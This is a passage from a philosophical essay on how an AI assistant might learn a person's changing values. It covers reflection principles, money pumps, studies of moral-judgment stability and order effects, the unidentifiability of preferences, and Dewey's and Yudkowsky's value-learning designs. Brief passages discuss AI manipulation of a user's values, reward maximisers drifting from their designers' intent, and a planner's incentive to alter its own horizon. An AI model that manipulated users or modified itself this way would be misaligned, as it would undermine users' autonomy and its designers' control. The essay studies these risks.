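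An assistant that chose actions by forecasting Ana's later attitudes to them could still make this error. Suppose it is deciding whether to book her a flu jab. At the end of the winter, she will know whether she caught flu, but she may have forgotten whether she had the jab. Since her health that winter is already settled, she will hope that she didn't have the jab and the sore arm that comes with it. An assistant that acted on this forecast would never book the jab.

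### Being glad afterwards

People often decide what to do by predicting that they will be glad they did it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, traces this habit to a third principle, which says that a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer it and will be in no worse a position to judge it then. The principle doesn't apply when drugs or misleading evidence would cause the later preference.

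Harman thinks the principle is false. In her main example, a fourteen-year-old girl is considering having a baby now instead of waiting until she is older. The girl knows that if she has the baby, she will love the child and be glad he exists, even if she recognises that her life would have gone much better had she waited. Harman thinks this later preference would be entirely reasonable, because the girl would then love that particular child. But she doesn't love him yet, so Harman thinks she should still prefer to wait.

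The girl would probably be glad whichever choice she made, since if she waited, she would come to love the child she had later. That shows something is wrong with the reasoning, but Harman doesn't think it fully explains the mistake. When people would be glad either way, they tend to conclude that both choices are reasonable, but having a baby at fourteen would still be unreasonable.

Harman gives a more controversial example of parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. She thinks they could reasonably be glad later that he became the person he is, but that they should have preferred the implant at the time. She recognises that many people would dispute this second claim. The girl's case is enough to support the point without this example.

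According to Harman, beliefs differ from preferences because they always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter stays the same. A later self with better evidence can therefore count as an expert. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves, which changes over time.

Her examples don't refute the conditional principle in its restricted form, because the girl wouldn't simply be responding to evidence. But they show that dividing changes into learning and corruption, which works fairly well for beliefs, leaves out an important kind of change in values. The mother's new attachment is neither a discovery about what she wanted at fourteen nor a fault in her judgment.

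Ana's assistant would need to allow for this. Suppose it predicts that if it signs her up for an angling club, she will make close friends there and be glad it did. She might be just as glad to have joined a choir. Her future attachment to the anglers is no reason for her to choose the club now, except to the extent that she already wants to make friends.

### Paying twice for the same dinner

Arntzenius links Desire Reflection to exploitation with an example about coffee and orange juice. Ana could lose money on her dinners in the same way. Suppose she has ordered fish for Friday. On Wednesday, she would rather have lentils on Friday, and the difference is worth $1.50 to her. She knows that by Thursday, after an evening of fishing videos, she will prefer fish by the same amount. The shop charges $1 to change an order.

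1. On Wednesday, she pays $1 to change Friday's dinner from fish to lentils.
2. On Thursday, she pays $1 to change it back.
3. On Friday, she eats the fish she would have had anyway, and she is $2 poorer.

We can tell that this went badly without settling any question about the ethics of fish, because on both days Ana would rather have had the fish for free than for $2. But each payment also looked worthwhile given her preferences at the time, and the loss doesn't show which day's preferences were at fault.

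If she knows on Wednesday that she will change the order back, she will keep her first dollar, because spending it would gain her nothing. Arntzenius accepts this but still thinks there is something "deeply worrying" about such a foreseeable switch.

Rabinowicz argues in *Money Pump with Foresight* that exploitation can show a person is irrational only if she loses by her own standards while knowing as much as the exploiter. He then shows that an exploiter who keeps coming back can sometimes exploit even a person who plans ahead. His example involves preferences that run in a circle, but a persistent exploiter can also succeed against someone whose preferences change.

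Suppose Ana has ordered two meals for Friday, one fish and one lentils. On Wednesday, the shop will offer to change the fish meal to lentils for $1. On Thursday, whatever she did on Wednesday, it will offer to change one lentil meal to fish for $1. Each meal of the kind she currently prefers is worth $1.50 to her, and each meal of the other kind is worth nothing.

| Changes Ana pays for | Friday's meals | Value by Wednesday's preferences | Value by Thursday's preferences |
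|---|---|---|---|
| None | One fish, one lentils | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Wednesday only | Two lentils | $2.00 | −$1.00 |
| Thursday only | Two fish | −$1.00 | $2.00 |
| Both | One fish, one lentils | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |

On Wednesday, Ana knows that she will pay for a change on Thursday whatever she does now. If she refuses today's offer, she will end up with two fish meals, worth −$1 by her present preferences. If she accepts, she will end up with one of each, worth −$0.50. So she accepts, and accepts again on Thursday. She ends up paying $2 for the order she began with, even though she foresaw every step.

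The table has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Hedden used this comparison to defend people who can be exploited by a money pump, which is a series of trades like the shop's. If two rational players can end up with an outcome they both like less than cooperation, perhaps two stages of one person's life can too.

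Gustafsson (2022) replies in *Money-Pump Arguments* that the comparison requires the players to want different things, whereas the person in his arguments has the same preferences throughout. Suppose Ana always prefers fish to lentils, lentils to eggs and eggs to fish, and has ordered fish. For $1, the shop will leave her order unchanged. If she refuses to pay, it will offer to swap the fish for lentils, and if she refuses that, for eggs.

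With foresight, she reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take the eggs over the fish. At the offer before that, she would in effect be choosing between lentils and eggs, and would take the lentils. Her first choice is therefore between fish for $1 and lentils. If she prefers the fish by more than $1, she pays, although she could have kept it for nothing by refusing every offer.

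That is a serious objection to circular preferences, since nothing changed that could excuse the loss. It doesn't apply to Ana's change between Wednesday and Thursday, where the comparison with two players fits exactly. Gustafsson himself sees nothing irrational in revising one's preferences.

Rabinowicz doubts that exploitation proves irrationality, even when preferences stay the same. He compares a person over time to a married couple with shared money and different tastes. A clever trader can sell to one and buy from the other, leaving the couple poorer though neither has made a mistake. The couple would do better to coordinate, and a person is better off being able to stick to a plan, but he doesn't think rationality requires either.

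Ana could avoid the loss by deciding on Wednesday to accept no changes and then sticking to that decision. An assistant might stick to it more reliably than she would, and on both days she would prefer refusing the two changes to making them. But this only gives the assistant a reason to keep to a plan, not a way to tell whether Ana really prefers fish or lentils.

### What greater awareness can be expected to do

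A person may have better reason to defer to a later self who sees possibilities she can't yet name. In *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, Steele and Stefánsson (2022) draw on a principle they call Preference Awareness Reflection. Roughly, the principle is that a person shouldn't expect greater awareness to change how she ranks her options. Her ranking may well change, but if she can already tell how, she should rank the options that way now.

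They state a more specific principle for the values of outcomes. Let v be Ana's present way of valuing outcomes, and v⁺ a way she might value them once she is more aware. For any outcome O,

v(O | she will have v⁺) = v⁺(O).

The principle applies only if she will become more aware without changing in any other way that makes her a worse judge. She must also be able to consider v⁺ as a possibility now, even if she doesn't know what would lead her to it.

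Suppose Ana is thinking of working on a trawler for the summer. She is sure she would discover sides of fishing she has never thought of, but she can't say what they are. She thinks there is a 0.75 chance that with this greater awareness she would value the summer at +4, and a 0.25 chance that she would value it at −8. She should therefore value it now at 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = +1. Steele and Stefánsson give this answer to Paul, who thinks people can't choose rationally when an option would transform them. They suggest that someone in Ana's position ask how a person exactly like her, only more aware, would judge the outcome.

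The average also requires that Ana's credences about events stay the same and that she not care which values she ends up with. The formula that Steele and Stefánsson finally reach also weights the later values by how likely they are overall, instead of how likely they are if she takes the job. As in the lottery, these probabilities can differ, because a summer on a trawler may itself make one set of later values more likely.

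The restriction to awareness also greatly limits when the principle applies. If Ana grew fond of the crew, her new values would come partly from attachment, as in Harman's examples, and the principle would no longer apply. Steele and Stefánsson accept that it may rarely apply.

Their defence of the general principle relies on avoiding a sure loss in a series of choices, so some of the doubts about Ana's dinners apply to it too. It is more persuasive here, though, because Ana already regards her later self as a better judge. If she ranks her options one way while expecting a judge she trusts to rank them the other way, she has a problem even if no trader is around to exploit it.

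The principle plays much the same role for values as the standard against predictable drift does for beliefs. It fits the open-revision view because it limits what Ana can coherently expect of her own reflection without giving her a rule for reflecting.

### The value of refining one's values

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, free information never lowers the expected value of a rational person's choice. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a similar theorem for thinking about one's values. It models this thinking as refinement, in which a person divides an option into more specific versions they hadn't distinguished before and then values each one.

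In their main example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange. At first, each thinks only of sharing it or fighting for all of it. On reflection, the arborist realises she wants the seeds, and the baker realises he wants the rind. Sharing the orange could therefore mean a very good division or a very bad one, depending on who gets which part.

The theorem relies on a reflection principle for refinement. Let U₀(A) be the present value of option A, and U₁(A) its value after refinement, when it equals the average value of its more specific versions, weighted by their probabilities. The principle is

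U₀(A) = E[U₁(A)].

It allows refinement to change how much the person values A, but she can't expect the change to raise or lower that value on average.

Suppose Ana values a fish dinner at +2 and going without at 0. She has never distinguished between farmed and wild fish, and thinks that she is equally likely to be served either. She considers two results of thinking about the difference equally likely:

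| Result of thinking it over | Value of farmed fish | Value of wild fish | Average | Best option, including no fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She comes to object to both | −3 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| She comes to like both more | +4 | +8 | +6 | +8 |
| Expected value | | | +2 | +4 |

The expected average is still +2, so Ana satisfies the principle. But after thinking, she can choose the best option instead of accepting the average, so she expects +4. She should think it over if the loss from doing so is less than 2.

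The proof uses the same idea. The better of two versions is always at least as good as any weighted average of them. The reflection principle implies that the expected average equals the option's current value, so free refinement can't lower the expected value of the best choice. London and Mohseni prove that the gain is strictly positive if the person is genuinely uncertain how the versions will turn out, which in their model means there is no chance she will value them equally. They also assume that deciding to think doesn't change the probability of anything else.

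If each round of thinking is worth less than the one before, a person should continue only while the next round's expected gain at least makes up for the time and effort it takes. If the next three rounds are worth 2, 0.8 and 0.3 to Ana, and the time and effort for each are worth 0.5 to her, she should stop after the second.

Refinement may also resolve a conflict between values without anyone deciding how much each value counts. Suppose a friend has invited Ana to dinner and cooked fish. Ana doesn't want to eat the fish, but she also doesn't want to hurt her friend's feelings. She may notice that one way to accept the invitation is to go and eat only the side dishes her friend is proudest of. If that serves both values better than anything else she could do, she needn't weigh kindness against avoiding fish. London and Mohseni show that, under suitable conditions, refinement has some chance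 of turning up such an option but is not guaranteed to.

The reflection principle matters a great deal because the theorem measures the gain from refining by the values the person will have afterward. Suppose a month of fishing videos would make Ana value every fish dinner 3 points more. Each dinner would then be 3 points better by her later values, even though the fish hadn't changed. A desire machine would produce an even larger apparent gain. The principle rules out counting either effect as refinement if she can foresee it. If she can't, the videos could shift her values without violating the principle.

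London and Mohseni also distinguish their theorem from cases in which people's commitments change. The theorem concerns commitments that a person already endorses and comes to specify more precisely. If Ana spent June distinguishing brief stress from prolonged suffering, the theorem may describe what she gained. It is much less useful to her if she simply came to care less about both.

### Desires as beliefs about the good

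The theory of belief would apply directly to Ana's values if her desires matched her beliefs about what is good. But David Lewis argued in 1988 that the simplest version of this idea conflicts with conditionalization, the rule his betting argument supports.

For any claim A, let Å be the claim that A is good. The desire-as-belief thesis says that a rational person desires A exactly as much as she believes it to be good:

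V(A) = P(Å),

with desirability measured from 0 to 1. Lewis's argument also needs an assumption called Invariance, that learning A doesn't change A's desirability. The argument then runs as follows:

1. By Invariance, A is as desirable after Ana learns it as it was before.
2. By desire-as-belief, her credence in Å must therefore also stay the same when she learns A, so P(Å) = P(Å|A).
3. But conditionalizing on some other claim can make those two credences differ.

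Suppose Ana's credence is 0.5 that she will have salmon tonight (A) and 0.4 that having it would be good (Å), and she treats the two claims as independent. Her credence that at least one is true is then 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.7. If she learns that at least one is true, her credence in Å rises to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, but her credence in Å given A is still 0.4. Invariance and desire-as-belief together require these two credences to be equal, so she can't conditionalize on what she learned and still satisfy both.

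Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), reject Invariance. In Jeffrey's theory, desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. Suppose a dry picnic is worth 10 to Ana and a wet one 0. If she thinks a dry day is 50% likely, she expects 5, so the news that it will be dry is worth +5. At 90%, she expects 9, so the same news is worth only +1. Once she is certain, the news is worth nothing, although she likes dry picnics as much as ever.

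This reply depends on where Jeffrey puts zero. If Ana's basic utilities and the zero point both stay fixed, a dry picnic remains worth 10 however likely it becomes, and Invariance holds. Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge that someone could keep Invariance by leaving Jeffrey's framework or by allowing what is already certain to vary in value. They think Jeffrey's choice is the natural one and changes only the numbers, not which possibilities are better than others.

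The simple thesis has another problem that doesn't depend on Invariance. Your credence that something is good doesn't measure how good it is. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, so by the thesis, saving her has a desirability close to 1. Saving both is about twice as desirable, but no credence can exceed 1. If you were 90% sure that saving Ann would be good and 95% sure that saving both would be, the thesis would make saving both only about 5% more desirable.

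The philosopher John Broome's desire-as-expectation thesis allows for degrees. Let Gᵢ be the claim that the world is good to degree i. Then

V(A) = Σ i × P(Gᵢ|A).

This is the calculation that gave Ana's fish meal a value of −4 in March, except that degrees of goodness replace basic utilities. It raises no difficulty about Invariance if basic utilities are fixed. But if we use Jeffrey's zero, each possibility's number shifts as Ana learns things, so Bradley and Stefánsson let the possibilities covered by each Gᵢ shift too. Which possibilities count as good to degree 5 then depends partly on her own attitudes.

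The formula therefore helps less with values than it first seems to. Broome offers it both to people who think that goodness depends on desires and to people who think it doesn't, and the two groups would explain Ana's change in June differently. Suppose she came to count a fish's suffering as −1 instead of −5. If goodness doesn't depend on her desires, she may have been uncertain in March, with a credence of 0.5 each that the right figure was −9 or −1. Her −5 would then have been their average, and in June she would have become convinced of −1. The standards for belief apply to that change, though no experiment could confirm that she was right.

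If her own attitudes determine how bad the suffering is, the −5 needn't have been an estimate of anything. She could have been certain of every relevant fact in March and still have minded the suffering less by June. The formula would then have to take her new attitude as given, as Bradley's generalised conditioning does.

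## Whether people revise their moral judgments by a rule that can be learned

The formulas for revising desires can't predict Ana's new attitudes, so an assistant would have to learn from how she has changed her mind before. That could fail if she follows no stable rule, or if nobody could distinguish her rule from others that fit the same record. Because it is always possible to find a function that fits a record of past judgments, a proposed rule has to predict judgments that weren't used to construct it.

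### How much judgments change when little happens

The kidney experiment by Keswani and colleagues shows how well such predictions work over a short period. Of the 1,410 participants, the analysis covers the 404 who passed the attention checks and gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five sessions, which were about two days apart on average and took place over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, who differed in up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered each time to make the pairs harder to remember.

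On average, people departed from their own usual answer to these six pairs 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. They were less consistent on pairs such as one where the first patient has two children and no convictions, and the second has four children, would gain five more years of life and has two convictions for violent crimes. People who weighed more features changed their answers more often. So did those who took longer to answer, which suggests haste wasn't the main cause.

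Keswani and colleagues also checked how often the models they had fitted to each person's separate sessions agreed about thousands of other pairs. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then split people at the median, once by how steady their answers were and once by how steady their models were.

| Answers | Models | People | Pattern across sessions |
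|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Began with simple models and relied increasingly on one feature |
| Steady | Changing | 49 | Began with more complex models and also simplified them |
| Changing | Steady | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
| Changing | Changing | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their weights |

People in the first two groups may have worked out what mattered most to them, or got tired and stopped looking at the rest. People in the last group may have treated every case separately or answered partly at random. They spent less time on each pair than the 55 people whose answers changed but whose models didn't.

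The evidence that people's weights really changed is weaker than it looks. The measure adds up the changes between sessions, so it can never go down, and randomness in a person's answers would change the fitted weights even if the person's own weights stayed the same.

Less steady people were harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model for each person and tested it on answers held out from training, the error rate for the 153 least steady people was up to 16 percentage points higher than for the 147 steadiest. With a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, but that model made more errors for every group. For the least steady group, models trained on one session usually became less accurate as more questions passed after that session.

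An earlier experiment helps show how much of this a fixed rule could produce. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to compare kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed 19 people in one study and 52 in a second, more complicated study. In the second study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time in the three easy repeated cases, but 86–88% of the time in the three controversial ones. Five of the 52 never changed an answer.

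Boerstler and colleagues then invented a perfectly consistent decision-maker, who gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer, breaks ties by the number of elderly dependents, and continues down a list of criteria. They applied this rule to the pairs each participant had seen, fitted a model to the choices from each session, and checked how often the models agreed.

| Linear models compared, second study | Average agreement |
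|---|---|
| Two people, each modelled on all their sessions | 77.7% |
| Two sessions of the same person | 82.7% |
| Two sessions of the perfectly consistent rule | 89.3% |

Even a rule that never changed appeared inconsistent about 11% of the time, because 60 choices aren't enough to infer it exactly. The rate for real people was only about 7 percentage points higher.

Some of those 7 points could come from slips in close calls. Both experiments used the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person scores two patients by fixed weights and chooses the higher-scoring one with odds of e^d to 1, where d is the difference between their scores. If d is 4, she chooses that patient 98% of the time. If d is 2, she chooses that patient 88% of the time, which is about how steady people were in the controversial cases. Boerstler and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often when their weights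 gave the two patients similar scores. So someone could change 12% of her answers to a hard case without changing her weights.

But weights for choosing between patients aren't yet a rule for revising judgments. Nobody gave the participants new evidence or arguments between sessions, so these experiments mostly measured how steady people's judgments are without them. Testing the fixed-rule view requires knowing how people's judgments change in response to such information. The choices were also hypothetical, the participants weren't doctors, and two weeks is a short time for people to change their minds about who should get a kidney.

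### Changes that people can explain

If moral judgments change for reasons, people should sometimes be able to report those reasons. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, and asked them again a week later. People changed their rating on a seven-point scale about half the time. In 14% of cases they moved from one side of the scale to the other, for example from "should do it" to "should not".

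Of these people, 241 gave usable answers in a third round a week later. Those who had changed a judgment between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again, whereas a change made for a good reason would normally last. About 16% said they had changed their mind through thought or discussion, but these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. General open-mindedness didn't predict who would change a judgment.

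Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that reasons explain few of the changes. That seems right for these dilemmas over these weeks, although people may forget a reason or never put it into words. The repeated changes also fit a simpler explanation, that some people are nearly undecided and give a different answer each time.

Arguments do change moral judgments under other conditions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments in which people revised a moral belief after reading a strong counter-argument, or gave up a judgment after noticing that it conflicted with a principle they accepted. In the 2026 experiment, brief chatbot conversations had lasting effects on people's moral values. Lasting effects are more than noise, so an assistant might learn to predict them. But it could predict the effect of a misleading chatbot just as well as that of a good argument.

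Getting people to think carefully doesn't always change their judgments, either. Byrd (2025), in *Reflection-Philosophy Order Effects and Correlations Across Samples*, gave people a test of reflective reasoning and asked them to make ten philosophical decisions. The order of the two tasks affected their scores on the reasoning test but not their philosophical decisions. A reasoning test is a mild prompt to reflect, so this result is weak evidence about someone who spends weeks on a question, as Ana did before June.

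### Changing the order

The order in which people learn evidence provides a more direct test of one rule, conditionalization. Someone who conditionalizes on two pieces of evidence ends up with the same credence whichever she learns first. Suppose Ana's credence that fish feel pain is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. The painkiller experiment multiplies those odds by six. She also reads that fish lack a brain region important for pain in people, which halves the odds. Assume the two findings are independent, given the truth about whether fish feel pain.

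| What Ana reads first | At the start | After the first finding | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The painkiller experiment | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| The brain finding | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.43 |

Under Jeffrey conditioning, the order of experiences can affect a person's final credence. If one experience sets Ana's credence to 0.8 and another sets it to 0.3, she ends up with whichever number came last. So if order affects how people revise their judgments, that counts against conditionalization, but they could still be following another fixed rule. Conditionalization and Jeffrey conditioning are rules for revising beliefs, so this applies to moral judgments only to the extent that people treat the cases they consider as evidence for moral claims.

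Researchers have often run this test on philosophers, who might be expected to do well at it. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. In one dilemma, Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, Push, the only way to save the five is to push a man into its path. People who saw Push first usually condemned it and then judged Switch about as harshly. Those who saw Switch first tended to accept it but still condemned Push. The order affected philosophers' judgments about as much as it affected everyone else's.

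In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would reduce the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop, a variant in which a lever drops the man through a trapdoor.

| Who rated the cases | Rated both cases the same, Switch first | Rated both cases the same, Switch second |
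|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw Switch and Push | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who saw Switch and Drop | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. It also affected the answers of philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about these cases.

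Wording also affected how philosophers chose between saving some people for certain and taking a gamble that might save everyone or no one. When the question described how many would die, 79% chose the gamble, compared with 32% when it described how many would be saved.

*Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* lists several studies by other researchers that found the same effect of Push on later judgments of Switch. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes later work with expert moral philosophers that confirmed the order findings and tested five more possible biases. The reason order matters is less clear. In *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, Mihailov and Hannikainen (2023) tested whether order effects occur without emotional engagement. They say that symmetric effects, in which each case influences judgments of the other, "remain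 a puzzle".

These ratings aren't a perfect test of conditionalization, though, because someone who sees Switch first rates it before she has seen Push, so she has less information than someone who sees it second. Horne and Livengood, in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish this kind of updating from order effects that remain once people have seen everything. They argue that, on any plausible reading, the argument from such effects to the unreliability of intuitions leads to an untenable conclusion.

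Their distinction matters less for philosophers who already know the cases. In the 2015 experiment, 77% of the philosophers said they were familiar with these dilemmas and the principle behind them, and the effect was no smaller for them. They seem unlikely to have learned anything from reading about Push again.

At the end of both experiments, participants were asked about the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. This is a cleaner test because everyone had seen all the cases by then. In the 2012 experiment, 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that arranging two pairs of dilemmas to favour or oppose the doctrine widened the gap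 to 70% against 28%.

In 2015, however, the figures were 59% and 62%, a small difference in the opposite direction. The best evidence against order independence thus failed to replicate, though the two results may not conflict, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman had also made other changes, such as adding the disaster questions just before this one.

A defender of the fixed-rule view can treat the effects of order as noise. On this account, Ana has a settled view about Switch, and reading about Push first distorts her report of it. An assistant could ask her about the cases in both orders, on different days, and average her ratings. Averaging works well if the errors are as likely to go one way as the other. But order changes judgments of Switch much more than judgments of Push, and usually in the same direction. If Ana accepts Switch when it comes first and condemns it when it comes second,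 the average might be "neither good nor bad", which she doesn't believe in either order.

These effects are also regular enough that people may be following a rule an observer could learn, which helps the defender's case. A rule such as "judge a new case like the last one, unless it involves pushing somebody" would predict many of these answers fairly well. But few philosophers would want an AI to treat that rule as people's values.

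Besides order independence, Bayesian updating implies that a person's latest credences contain everything she needs from her past evidence. Sarnoff (2025) also tests this in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*. If Ana's moral judgments worked like that, her assistant could discard its record of how she reached them, but it would then have no record to distinguish September from January.

### Telling values from mistakes

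An observer with a complete record of what Ana does, who can predict what she would do in any situation, still might not be able to work out what she wants. Suppose she always chooses lentils over fish. She may prefer lentils and choose what she prefers, prefer fish but reliably choose what she likes less, or have no preference and order lentils out of habit. Her orders would be the same in all three cases.

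Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They represent a person by a reward function R, which says what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. The observer sees only her behaviour π, and

p(R) = π.

For any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner makes the equation true. The simplest proof uses a planner that ignores R and always produces π. Watching Ana for longer can't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows everything she would do.

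Choosing the simplest explanation of Ana's behavior would favor "Ana wants exactly what she does" over a more realistic account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. "Ana wants exactly what she does" takes hardly any more code than a description of what she does, while a realistic account also has to specify how strong each of her biases is in different situations. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

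An AI can't even distinguish a person's values from their opposite by simplicity alone. If a planner that maximises a reward function R fits Ana's behaviour, so does one that minimises −R, and the second program is only a couple of minus signs longer. The AI could therefore conclude that she hates everything she pursues.

The proof about opposite values assumes only a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that a realistic account is longer than the silly ones is a plausible conjecture. They conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about what people want or how they reason that no observation of behaviour could supply. People must rely on such assumptions too, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

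### Two rules for the same year

The same difficulty affects revision rules. The observer looks for the rule that Ana, by her own standards, ought to use to revise her judgments, rather than for a reward function. Because her judgments also depend on how well she follows that rule, the observer needs an account of that too, which takes the place of the planner.

She might be following either of two rules. Under an evidence rule, she changes her view of a fish meal only in response to considerations about whether fish feel pain. Under an immersion rule, she moves towards the attitude of whatever has been occupying her. The article in March gave her evidence of pain and was also sympathetic to fish. Her thinking before June weakened that evidence and also occupied her for a long time with arguments for eating fish. Both rules can therefore produce the values she placed on a fish meal in the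 earlier example until the videos, when the rules give different values.

| Month | What occupied Ana | Evidence rule | Immersion rule | Her judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Nothing new | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| March | An article on fish pain | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| June | Doubts about the experiment | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| September | Fishing videos | +0.5 | +2 | +2 |

Before September, the assistant couldn't have told the rules apart. It might have experimented, for example by showing Ana a dull table of strong evidence one week and a charming film with no evidence the next. But she can read the article for the first time only once, and whatever the assistant shows her may change the judgments it is trying to study. It could learn from other people who have read similar things, if it assumes that she revises her views as they do.

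Ana's judgment in September settles the matter in favour of the immersion rule only if she made no mistake. She may follow the evidence rule and have misapplied it in September. Or eating fish may have been fine by her own standards all year, and the article may have upset her so much that she took until September to recover. In that case, the assistant would have had reason to keep the article from her. Further judgments cannot rule out any of these accounts if they could also be mistaken.

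If the videos misled Ana, the simpler account of her judgments is the wrong one. The immersion rule explains all four judgments without any mistakes, while the evidence rule needs an extra clause about September. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI manipulates someone when it pushes her into situations where she acts badly by her own reward function. By a similar standard, the feed manipulated Ana if she follows the evidence rule, but only gave her new input if she follows the immersion rule.

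Keswani and colleagues survey methods for dealing with changing preferences, and these methods make similar assumptions. One gives more weight to a person's latest choices, which would favour the September choices over the June ones. Another tries to be robust to random errors, but the effect of a month of videos isn't random. Others model how people learn their own preferences as they choose, and aim for the preferences people will eventually settle on. Each method could be right for some people in the kidney experiment, but their choices alone don't show which method is right for whom.

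Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. If Ana says that she follows the evidence about pain and is annoyed to learn how the feed works, that supports the evidence rule. But people don't always describe their own reasoning accurately. In the kidney experiment, those with the steadiest answers named more features as important than their choices seemed to depend on. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's self-assessments can vary with details as trivial as question order, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. An assistant that trusts Ana's explanation makes a normative assumption, though probably a better one than it would make by trusting her September order.

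The AI could also borrow assumptions that most people share. Ana's friends would probably agree that a feed designed to keep her watching is a poor guide to what she values. They might well disagree about June, when one friend would see careful thought and another would see someone looking for an excuse to eat fish. Their answers may also depend on where they grew up, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

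## AI designs that learn a revision rule and run it forward

If a designer accepts the fixed-rule view and is willing to supply the assumptions about Ana that her behaviour can't settle, the assistant still needs a way to learn the rule by which she revises her judgments and to work out what that rule would yield. Two older proposals, Daniel Dewey's value learner and Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, come closest to this, but they share a difficulty. A revision rule is a function, so it yields a judgment only when given an input, and an AI that acts in the world supplies part of that input itself.

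### Dewey's value learner

According to LessWrong's *value learning*, Dewey argued against plain reinforcement learning because an agent that maximises a reward can drift away from what its designers wanted the reward to measure. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that starts out unsure which utility function is correct. It weighs a set of candidates by the evidence and chooses the action a with the highest value of

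Σₕ P(h | past, a) × Σ_U U(h) P(U | h).

Here h is a complete history of the agent's actions and observations up to some final time. The inner sum adds up the scores that each candidate utility function U gives that history, weighted by how probable U would be after h. The outer sum weights each history by how likely it is if the agent does a.

The agent therefore judges a plan by what it will have learned by the end, rather than by what it thinks now. *Value learners & wireheading* shows why this matters with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. Suppose both places are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 10, and checking where the customer is subtracts 1. If the drone scored plans by its present half-and-half mixture, a sandwich delivered to either place would be worth 5, and checking would only lose a point. Dewey's drone expects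 5 if it guesses and 9 if it checks first, so it checks.

In this design, the designer fixes the candidate utility functions and the rule P(U|h) for weighing them. The agent learns which candidates deserve weight by observing what happens, and the process stops at the final time. *Value learners & wireheading* also points out that the inner sum gives a single number for each history, so the agent is equivalent to one with a single utility function that never changes. This design is about as pure an example of the fixed-rule view as possible, but it makes any mistake in P(U|h) permanent.

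No real program can consider every history to the end of time, so it has to stop somewhere, and that also causes a problem. Suppose Ana's assistant plans twelve weeks ahead and makes a new plan every week. Next week it will count a thirteenth week that it now ignores. By its present standard that week is a distraction, so the assistant has a reason to alter itself to look only eleven weeks ahead next time.

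### Coherent extrapolated volition

A designer still has to decide how probable each candidate should be after each history. De Font-Reaulx's proposal to infer values from more basic ones would supply part of the answer. Yudkowsky (2004) had already suggested a more ambitious answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, based on what people would want if they revised their views under better conditions.

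In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B. For humanity, he sets the target as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", with further conditions.

For Ana, knowing more would include knowing whether fish feel pain. Thinking faster would mean finishing in a moment the reflection that took her until June, along with any that would have followed. She would also be more the person she wishes she were, so if she wishes she weren't so easily swayed by what she watches, the AI would leave out the effect of the feed. Yudkowsky gives a similar example of a man who wants to kill someone but hopes to outgrow the hatred behind the wish. People would also have "grown up farther together", so the AI has to model how they would influence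 one another. It then acts where their extrapolated wishes agree.

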